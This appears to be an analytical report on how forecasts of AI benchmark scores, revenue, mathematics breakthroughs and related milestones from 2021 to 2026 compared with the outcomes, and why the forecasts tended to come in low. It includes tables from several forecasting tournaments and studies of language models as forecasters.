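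| Benchmark | Combined forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |

Both vision results were within the range forecasters considered plausible. The MATH and MMLU results were far out in the tails of the forecast distributions. Forecasters had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025.

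Hypermind's cap on the spread of forecasts may have made the MMLU miss look worse than it was, but a separate commission suggests that the surprise on MATH was real. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score, and they could enter any distribution. Google's Minerva reached about the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast in 2022.

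The size of the MATH error was partly due to luck. Google published Minerva's result on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. Until then, the record was about 7%. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been nearly six points too high instead of 38 points too low. Progress on a benchmark can come in jumps, so the accuracy of a forecast for a single date depends heavily on whether that date falls before or after a jump.

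Forecasts for June 2023 were better. Steinhardt's personal forecasts, published in July 2022, slightly overestimated progress on MATH and slightly underestimated it on MMLU. The MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. The Metaculus community did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters, who had an extra month of information, got MATH roughly right, but the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution. All of these comparisons rest on only two questions.

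Prieto found a more mixed pattern in the forecasts that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. For the 69 of 111 questions that had a clear answer by June 2023, Prieto checked where each result fell within the forecast distribution. If forecasts aren't systematically too high or too low, a tenth of the results should fall below the 10th percentile, half below the median, and so on.

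The forecasts on the 69 questions passed this test as a group, but only because errors in different categories cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of new papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though chance could explain that difference.

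The forecasts weren't very informative, even with prize money. Their average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all numeric questions on Metaculus, and about 30% did worse than an even spread over the allowed range. Forecasts about two years ahead were no worse than those less than a year ahead. When forecasters were too optimistic, they were often far too optimistic. The result was then more likely to be below the 10th percentile of the forecast than between the 10th and 50th, although with well-calibrated forecasts it would be between the 10th and 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

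Some of the overestimates have little to do with AI progress. The TOP500 list leaves out many AI clusters, and the number of papers published in a six-month period may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. The tournament can't show how forecasters deal with today's pace of progress, because most of its questions resolved before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

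The earliest records show no clear sign that forecasters underestimated AI. The smaller Metaculus series from the winter of 2019–20 had different questions and forecasters from the tournament, so its results should be considered separately. By 2023, it had 23 resolved yes/no questions and 11 numeric ones. Prieto found no lean towards fast or slow progress, and only very weak signs that the yes/no forecasts were too cautious. Prieto also cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

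### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The signs were much clearer in the tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022. It had 169 participants, who could win rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and the institute scored them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four AI results stood out. One of them was on QuALITY, a benchmark that tests whether a model can answer questions about long texts. The institute's summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

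| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The domain experts gave these outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but still considered all of them unlikely. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be 1 in 500 by the experts' figures and 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. The combined result was less surprising than those odds suggest, because a single strong model can do well on all of these tests.

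Some superforecasters also seem to have missed recent news. In the first stage of the tournament, they put the 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score at 55%, even though Minerva had just reached 50.3%. They raised their forecasts substantially before the final stage.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a comparison group of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

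Participants overestimated progress in two climate technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times the actual amount. General pessimism about technology therefore can't explain the low forecasts of AI progress.

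Individual participants, including the superforecasters, were no more accurate than two simple methods, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The mix of questions favoured both methods, since many concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median was more accurate than assuming no change, but not that it was more accurate than extending the trend.

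The institute had also hoped to learn whose long-term warnings to trust. It found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about existential risk, so these results don't support either the optimists or the pessimists. The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

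### Forecasts for 2025

In AI Digest's survey, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most joined through the website's newsletter or its posts on X. They were not typical of the public, or even of AI researchers. According to Epoch AI, half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less.

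The combined forecast on each question is the median of the individual medians, according to *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development and helped run the survey. Some of the starting scores changed because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The table shows the updated scores.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
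|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk rating to medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
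| OpenAI raises its rating for biological and similar weapons to high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion rating to high | Medium | 40% chance | No answer |
| OpenAI raises its model autonomy rating to medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

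Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks. That is fair for FrontierMath and RE-Bench. The RE-Bench result is less certain than it looks, though, because the final score came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and nobody had tested some of its strongest rivals. If one of them would have scored higher, the forecast was too low.

On Cybench, the forecast was 20 points too low. The OSWorld forecast looked six points too low until a later correction to the result raised the error to almost 13 points.

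The forecast was clearly too high on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 problems from real software projects. The forecast was that a single model would solve 88% of them. Epoch AI has tested many models on the benchmark, and 87% of the problems were solved by at least one of them, so a single model would have had to solve slightly more problems than all of those models together.

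The forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings were no better than guesses. Their average Brier score on the three questions that resolved was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would have scored by answering 50% every time. The largest error was on weapons, where many forecasters doubted that AI could give real help to people with only basic training.

The largest error in the survey was on revenue, which ended the year at nearly twice the forecast. An outdated starting figure explains only part of this. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic would have given only $19.2 billion. Forecasters who could keep updating did better. In Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024), a version of the same question with 13 forecasters, the estimate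 was $29.9 billion at one point before the question closed. That forecast may have come much later than AI Digest's, so comparing the two isn't a fair test of the forecasters' skill.

Forecasters most clearly overestimated the growth in public concern. The median forecaster expected it to grow about fivefold, but it grew by roughly half. Some respondents had thought that job losses and worries about AI safety would bring a surge of attention. The question covered computers and technology in general, so it is only a rough measure of concern about AI.

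People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, which is known for expecting rapid progress, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Their colleague Eli Lifland, who chose the scoring method and decided how the questions resolved, stayed anonymous on the leaderboard.

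The blog Planned Obsolescence describes one individual's forecasts from December 2024 that were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue, the opposite of the errors often attributed to AI enthusiasts.

### Forecasts for 2026 and beyond

Most of LEAP's questions have deadlines in 2027, 2030 or 2040, so any judgement of its accuracy is provisional. Early results are also bound to make forecasters look too pessimistic about benchmarks. A record score can only rise, so a forecast for 2030 can be proved too low at any time but can't be proved too high until the end of 2030. For example, the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, and it will take four more years to find out if that is an overestimate.

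Even so, some of the errors are already very large. In the summer of 2025, LEAP asked for the best score on the first three tiers of FrontierMath. Murphy and colleagues report these medians:

| Date | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 31% | 27% |
| End of 2027 | 55% | 38% |
| End of 2030 | 75% | 50% |

The score at the end of 2025 was nearly 41%, above the experts' median forecast but just inside the range to which the typical expert gave a 50% chance (23% to 41%). Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports a score of 94% by September 2026. The typical expert had given only a 25% chance of a score above 93%, even by the end of 2030. *Introducing LEAP* reports that 23% of experts and 6% of the public had expected AI to nearly exhaust the benchmark (which the organisers defined as scoring at least 90%) by 2030.

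AI Digest's respondents came much closer to the 2025 score than LEAP's members did, with a forecast of 40%, even though they answered about half a year earlier. They may have been better informed or more optimistic about AI. They had also seen a starting score of 24% from OpenAI's tests, while LEAP's members saw 19% from Epoch AI's.

Traders on Manifold overestimated progress on the FrontierMath benchmark for 2025 and underestimated it for 2026. In *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?*, they expected a score of 55%, which was much too high, although they gave a 56% chance to the range from 40% to 74%, which just included the result. At one point, prices implied a 41% chance in *Will an AI achieve >80% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* and a 29% chance in *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* AI passed both thresholds months before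 the deadline.

LEAP's forecasts for hard programming problems became outdated even faster. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, members predicted the best score on the hard section of the LiveCodeBench Pro benchmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, the institute learned that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. According to Todd, the best score at the end of 2025 was 53%.

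The hard section had only 15 problems, so these percentages are rough. GPT-5.2 solved five. If the problems are a random sample of similar ones, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 58%. A reader of the institute's report also pointed out that when the survey opened, the four best models had each solved one problem and together had solved three different ones, or 20%, which makes the jump to 33% look smaller. The forecast was still wrong, because the question asks for the highest score that any single model achieves.

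Forecasters were also cautious about METR's time horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that a model came close to the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 before the survey had closed. Todd, a LEAP member, had forecast six hours and in October considered that on track.

Revenue grew faster than expected for a second year. Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, according to Todd. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the total at $105 billion by August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. The superforecasters expected revenue to triple in 2026, which was at the low end of recent growth, since it had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025.

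Extending the trend worked better. Epoch AI had calculated that Anthropic's revenue could overtake OpenAI's by mid-2026 if both companies kept growing at recent rates. It warned that this method was aggressive, since such growth often slows, and both companies reportedly expected it to. By the end of July, Anthropic's revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion, well over half of the combined total. But extrapolation can also overestimate growth, and Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

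*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, underestimated revenue even though its critics considered it extreme. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. On most other measures, it projected somewhat faster progress than has occurred. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of the pace it described.

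Measurement error may explain part of a smaller miss. LEAP asked what share of American working hours would involve help from generative AI. Most forecasters expected about 4% by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%. But LEAP had shown its members a starting figure of 2% for late 2024, which the researchers who produced it later revised to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Forecasters who expected the share to double may therefore have overestimated its growth while underestimating its level.

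Forecasters did well at predicting AI's effect on the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one.

In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated the actual results most, AI experts came closer, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what those leaders predicted would happen in six months typically took six to 18 months. This is a reasonable reading of the benchmark and revenue figures, but Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and company leaders rarely give probabilities that can be scored. For example, *Introducing LEAP* quotes Elon Musk's remark in December 2024 that it was "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025.

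Events can also narrowly miss a question's criteria. In a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, LEAP asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2030. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the order didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models. The order therefore doesn't affect the forecast's score, though someone who wanted to know how soon governments would start intervening would probably call the forecast too slow.

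In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) reviewed a more varied set of predictions, made that January. It had given five tasks an 80% chance of being done by AI during 2026, and five others a 20% chance. By 13 August, AI had clearly managed two: playing a Pokémon game as well as a typical ten-year-old, and solving the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Two others were arguable. AI could probably produce a simple story game from a short prompt, and it had proved results worthy of a leading mathematics journal, though some people doubted that it could write them up well enough. It was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

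The author concludes that milestones are arriving 30–50% faster than expected. The count alone doesn't establish this, because a well-calibrated forecaster would expect AI to reach five of the ten milestones by the end of the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2), and it had reached between two and four with four and a half months left. The stronger evidence is in mathematics, where the author judges AI to be well ahead of the predictions. In logistics and video, it is roughly on schedule.

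### The surprise in mathematics

In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected these seven famous problems in 2000 and offered a prize for each, and only one had been solved by the time of the survey. Todd reports that the researchers' median answer was about 2054.

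LEAP's experts expected a breakthrough sooner. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, they estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives their median estimates as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. But the experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of them put the chance at 50% or more and another quarter at 10% or less.

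Optimists on the panel often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium problems and might do so within a year and a half. People later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. One sceptical expert cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. Other sceptics argued that a Millennium problem can take a whole career, unlike Olympiad problems, which can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques.

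Metaculus asked forecasters how many of the unsolved problems on the FrontierMath Open Problems list AI would have solved by 1 May 2026. The answer was one or none. The 118 forecasters had given that outcome about a 63% chance, with 29% on two problems and 8% on more than two, so if anything they had slightly overestimated progress.

Then progress became much faster. In July, several AI systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad. By mid-August, according to Planned Obsolescence, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

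In September 2026, AI appears to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, 28 years before the date in the researchers' survey and about 20 months after Hassabis's remark. Todd says formally validating the result could take several years. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given a 7% chance of a Millennium problem being solved by the end of 2027, an estimate he now calls "woefully off". Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who had predicted such progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

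LEAP's 10% is a smaller error than it may seem. Events with a 10% chance do happen, and some members were forecasting the prize process as well as the mathematics. The Clay Institute awards a prize only after a solution has been published for at least two years, and many members who gave low forecasts argued that this made a "yes" by 2027 or even 2030 almost impossible. Their answers therefore don't show how soon they expected AI to find a proof. The researchers' date of 2054 is harder to defend, although it too is only a median, and the respondents must have given some probability to much earlier dates.

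### The results side by side

The table gives the main forecasts and outcomes. For forecasts whose deadlines haven't arrived, the last column applies only if results so far settle the direction of the error or make one direction very likely.

| Source of the forecast | Horizon | Forecast | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest: MATH | 9 months, to June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too low |
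| Steinhardt's contest: MMLU | 9 months, to June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | Too low |
| Steinhardt's contest: altered images | 9 months, to June 2022 | 70.4% | Somewhat lower | Too high |
| Steinhardt's contest: video | 9 months, to June 2022 | 73.0% | Somewhat higher | Too low |
| Open Philanthropy's tournament: benchmarks | Mostly up to about 2 years | Various | Above forecast on average | Too low |
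| Open Philanthropy's tournament: computing power and papers | Mostly up to about 2 years | Various | Below forecast on average | Too high |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: superforecasters on four AI results | 2–3 years | 9.7% chance on average | All four happened | Too low |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: experts on the same results | 2–3 years | 24.6% chance on average | All four happened | Too low |
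| AI Digest: FrontierMath | 1 year, to end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| AI Digest: RE-Bench | 1 year, to end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| AI Digest: Cybench | 1 year, to end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| AI Digest: OSWorld | 1 year, to end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| AI Digest: SWE-bench Verified | 1 year, to end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| AI Digest: revenue of three companies | 1 year, to end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
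| AI Digest: public concern | 1 year, to end of 2025 | 2% | 0.625% | Too high |
| LEAP experts: FrontierMath | About 5 months, to end of 2025 | 31% | 40.7% | Too low |
| LEAP experts: FrontierMath | About 5 years, to end of 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 | Too low |
| LEAP experts: LiveCodeBench Pro (hard) | 5 years, to end of 2030 | 33% | 53% by end of 2025 | Too low |
| LEAP experts: 80% time horizon | 8 months, to end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 and rising | Probably too low |
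| Superforecasters: revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | To end of 2026 | $90 billion | $105 billion by August 2026 | Too low |
| AI researchers: major open mathematics problem | 30 years | 2054 | Apparent solution in September 2026 | Probably too late |
| LEAP experts: Millennium problem | About 2 years, by 2027 | 10% chance | Apparent solution in September 2026, not yet formally validated | Probably too low |

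## Why capability forecasts tended to come in low

Superforecasters, who had earned their title mainly on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI test scores by more than the domain experts did. Part of the problem may be their usual method, which is to start with how often similar things have happened before (the base rate) and adjust slightly for whatever is unusual about the present. Astral Codex Ten suggests that on AI this may work less well than reasoning from a big idea, a method that usually fails. Here the big idea is scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power and data.

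### Base rates and steepening trends

Suppose a measure of AI progress has doubled every year for at least five years and then starts to quadruple every year. A forecaster who uses the average number of doublings per year over the past five years will predict twofold growth in the first year of the new trend, then 2.3-fold, 2.6-fold, 3-fold and 3.5-fold growth in the next four. A single change in the trend therefore makes five forecasts in a row too low, although each is closer than the last.

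According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. People had solved one of the seven problems in about 25 years, a rate of 4% a year, so the forecast was close to the historical rate.

Reliance on base rates can't fully explain the low forecasts. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament greatly overestimated progress in carbon removal, so they didn't always keep their forecasts close to past rates of progress. AI researchers, who aren't known for starting from base rates, also greatly underestimated AI progress in mathematics.

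### Percentage points and log-odds

Todd blames some of his low forecasts on misreading benchmark scores. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%. A weak model can solve few of the problems on a very hard benchmark, so early improvements barely change the score. Later, the same amount of improvement lets models solve many more problems.

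Log-odds, the logarithm of a score divided by its distance from 100%, allow for this. A score of 2% has log-odds of ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.89, and a score of 40% has log-odds of −0.41. If a model's score rises from 2% to 40% in a year at a steady rate in log-odds, it gains 0.87 every three months. Someone who sees only the first three months and extends them in percentage points gets a very different result:

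| | Start | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady in log-odds | 2% | 4.7% | 10% | 22% | 40% |
| Steady in percentage points | 2% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 10% | 13% |

The record on FrontierMath rose by about this much between late 2024 and the end of 2025. At the same rate in log-odds, it would have reached about 90% by September 2026, and at the same rate in percentage points, about 70%. The actual score was 94%. This is only one benchmark, picked with hindsight, and the record rose much less smoothly than in the table, since OpenAI's o3 raised it from 2% to about 25% almost at once.

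Similar reasoning led forecasters to overestimate progress on SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch AI, some argued that scores rise quickly once a benchmark reaches the steep part of its S-curve. But an S-curve is steepest at 50%, and the record score was already 72%.

LEAP's median expert expected progress on FrontierMath to slow even in percentage points, so misreading the scale doesn't explain these forecasts either. In Epoch AI's tests, the record had risen by about 17 percentage points in the months before the survey. The median expert expected it to rise by 24 points over 2026 and 2027, and by 20 points in the three years after that.

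### Expecting fast progress to fade

AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. That was reasonable given the uncertainty, but progress stayed on the faster trend, so the forecasts were too low. Todd also thinks he gave too little weight to the possibility that progress would speed up again.

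Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel seem to have expected a slowdown as late as spring 2026. Their median forecast was that the 80% time horizon would rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling every seven months. By November, the time horizon was reportedly doubling every 3.6 months, although that figure comes from a newer set of tasks.

Some researchers had explicitly argued that progress was slowing. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) used METR's own data to argue that capabilities were levelling off or perhaps growing linearly. It modelled improvements in base models separately from improvements in reasoning, and offered the result as an alternative to the exponential view rather than a refutation. METR's later measurements favour the exponential view.

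### One error counted many times

Some forecasting experts told Astral Codex Ten that there may be nothing to explain. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's "95%" forecasts fail one time in 20, and AI capabilities tend to rise together. On this view, forecasters made one mistake, underestimating AI progress between 2022 and 2026, which affected dozens of questions.

Statisticians have a simple formula for how much a set of related questions can tell them. If any two forecast errors have a correlation of ρ, then n questions carry as much information as this many independent ones:

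> n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Averaging reduces independent errors because they tend to cancel out, but it can't remove the part that all the errors share. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, 20 questions are equivalent to 20/(1 + 19 × 0.5), or about two, independent questions, and a thousand questions would still be equivalent to only about two.

How bad the record looks depends heavily on how many of the results are independent. If a forecaster's medians are sound, each result has an even chance of coming in above the median. Twenty independent results would all come in high about one time in a million, but two would do so one time in four. The four AI results that surprised superforecasters in the 2022 tournament may be little more evidence of bias than one or two independent results.

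Luck is a weaker explanation when the misses continue for several years. Someone forecasting in 2025 starts from the scores of 2025, which already include the surprises of 2022. If the new forecast is sound, the next result is as likely to be below it as above it, regardless of earlier misses. Steinhardt's contest, the 2022 tournament and LEAP's forecasts from 2025 and 2026 might count as three or four separate tests. The chance of all of them coming in low by luck would then be one in eight for three tests, or one in 16 for four.

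These cases are suggestive but not conclusive, particularly because they are the ones people noticed. The forecasts for June 2023 were mostly about right, AI Digest's were close on two of five benchmarks, and the earliest Metaculus series did not lean high or low. Shared error probably explains why the list of misses is so long, but it explains less well why LEAP's members were still forecasting a slowdown after two years of faster progress.

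Repeated revisions in one direction would be another sign of a real bias, because anyone who expects to raise a forecast later should raise it now. LEAP respondents have twice predicted how large AI's impact will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts. A single revision could be a response to news, so the next few rounds will be more informative.

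### Who answered, and how carefully

Many of the forecasts were quick guesses. Todd calls his own LEAP forecasts rushed. In AI Digest's survey, people who gave low forecasts for RE-Bench tended to offer thin reasons, and one called their number a naive guess. But carelessness also led some people to forecast an average RE-Bench score above the maximum possible, which is about 1.82, judging by the limits given for its seven tasks.

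The survey's worst benchmark miss was on Cybench, and Epoch AI found two likely causes in the forecasters' written explanations. Some forecasters said the tasks were hard but didn't extend the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because doing so would bring scrutiny. The second reason is about company behaviour, so knowing more about the technology would not have corrected it.

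The outdated starting figure in the revenue question accounts for roughly 40% of that miss, assuming forecasters would have expected the same growth rate from the corrected figure. On SWE-bench Verified, some forecasters worked from an old record of 55% instead of the newer record of 72%, yet the median forecast was still too high.

The survey provides little evidence that scepticism about AI made forecasts too low. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts, but they were no more accurate than everyone else. Nearly all respondents expected fast progress by ordinary standards, though, so this comparison is weak evidence about real sceptics. Beliefs about human-level AI also don't directly determine benchmark forecasts. The researcher Ege Erdil, for example, has argued that human-level AI is decades away, but he mainly disagrees with more bullish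 forecasters about how much benchmark scores mean.

About a third of respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The ranges contained it 87% of the time on RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 77% on FrontierMath, 70% on Cybench and 58% on revenue. These forecasters had about the right level of confidence on most of the benchmarks, but were too confident about revenue.

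### Errors outside the benchmarks

Prieto suggested that the early record shows AI improving surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while attention and practical effects lag behind. That would explain why forecasters overestimated public concern and the number of new papers, but not why they have since underestimated revenue two years in a row.

These measures depend on different things. Developers can work directly on raising a benchmark score. AI Digest's measure of public concern rises only if more people name technology as the country's main problem. Supercomputer rankings depend largely on purchasing plans. Prieto saw no obvious common cause behind the tournament's largest errors.

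Revenue can also grow very quickly without much effect on the economy. The $105 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning by August 2026 is about a third of 1% of annual US output. Forecasters could therefore be badly wrong about revenue and still be right that GDP would hardly change.

Epoch AI adds that forecasters had worse data on real-world effects than on benchmarks. Poor data makes errors larger but doesn't push them in one direction. A forecaster can also underestimate what AI will be able to do while overestimating how quickly people will react to it, and these two errors partly cancel out in a forecast about jobs or public opinion.

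### AI forecasters on AI progress

AI forecasters have caught up with top human forecasters on general questions, but the 5% forecast for a Millennium problem suggests that they share the human tendency to underestimate AI progress. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six language models when various scientific advances would become public. All six tended to give dates that were too late, with median errors ranging from four months to more than two years. In one example, the record on a version of OSWorld stood at 79.6% in April 2026, and the models had to predict when it would reach 83%. It did so in May, earlier than any of the six had predicted.

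The models' forecasts were also late in other fields. On a scale where 1 means the right month every time, they averaged 0.48 on AI advances and between 0.20 and 0.29 in biology, chemistry, physics and medicine. Some of the lateness comes from the test's design, because its scored questions cover only advances that had happened by March 2026. It excludes advances that people expected by then but that hadn't happened, for which forecasts would have been too early.

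Better information helped only a little. GPT-5.4's score on dates rose by 0.07 when it could search for material from before its training cut-off, and by another 0.44 when it could search without restriction, which could turn up the answer. On 100 AI-related events, people scored 0.65 and the older GPT-4o scored 0.54 with the same evidence, though some of the people may have remembered the events.

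Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that prompting an AI forecaster to assume fast AI progress doesn't correct its forecasts. When told to adopt the views of people who expect rapid progress, the system gives higher numbers on every AI question without working out what those views imply. A buyer could instead ask for forecasts conditional on superintelligence arriving by 2030. But AI systems have been worse at conditional questions, and whatever makes their dates too late might also affect their reasoning about a world with superintelligence.

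### Corrections and the risk of overcorrecting

Showing forecasters the trend takes little effort, but it doesn't seem to be enough to prevent low forecasts. LEAP gives its members past data where it exists, and their medians were still low.

Some evidence supports updating forecasts more often. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after the end of 2025, once he stopped expecting the old trend to return and started reading benchmark scores differently. His time-horizon forecast fits that account better than his revenue forecast does. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and markets. Buyers could then see which group had learned from its mistakes.

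New information can also lead forecasters to overcorrect. AI Digest's median forecast for FrontierMath was around 30% below the eventual result before OpenAI announced o3, and about 10% above it afterwards. Epoch AI's own analyst, impressed by o3, thought 75% was a reasonable forecast for the end of 2025, but it proved far too high.

Mixing trend models into forecasts may be the most promising way to correct them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale of capability and extrapolates the trend among the leading models. A forecast made this way in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress. The researchers chose that date as a near-worst case, because the first reasoning models were about to appear. Simple trend extrapolation also did well in the 2022 tournament, though the mix of questions favoured it.

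Extrapolating a trend is risky because the trend can break. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave 27 language models the rising part of 50 simulated epidemics, as unlabelled numbers, and asked for forecasts. Each epidemic grew exponentially until public-health measures reversed it. More capable models did worse, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. When growth was linear before the fall, more capable models did better (+0.61). In the epidemics, the more capable models had detected the exponential growth and raised their high-end forecasts to match, but left their low-end forecasts unchanged.

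Adding a warning that the trend "may or may not continue" made little difference on real COVID-19 and hyperinflation data, though it helped somewhat on house prices. Telling the models what the numbers represented solved the problem for COVID-19 but not for hyperinflation. Claude Opus 4.6's forecast for Brazilian prices in the 1980s included a comment that a currency reform might stabilise them, but its median was about seven million times too high.

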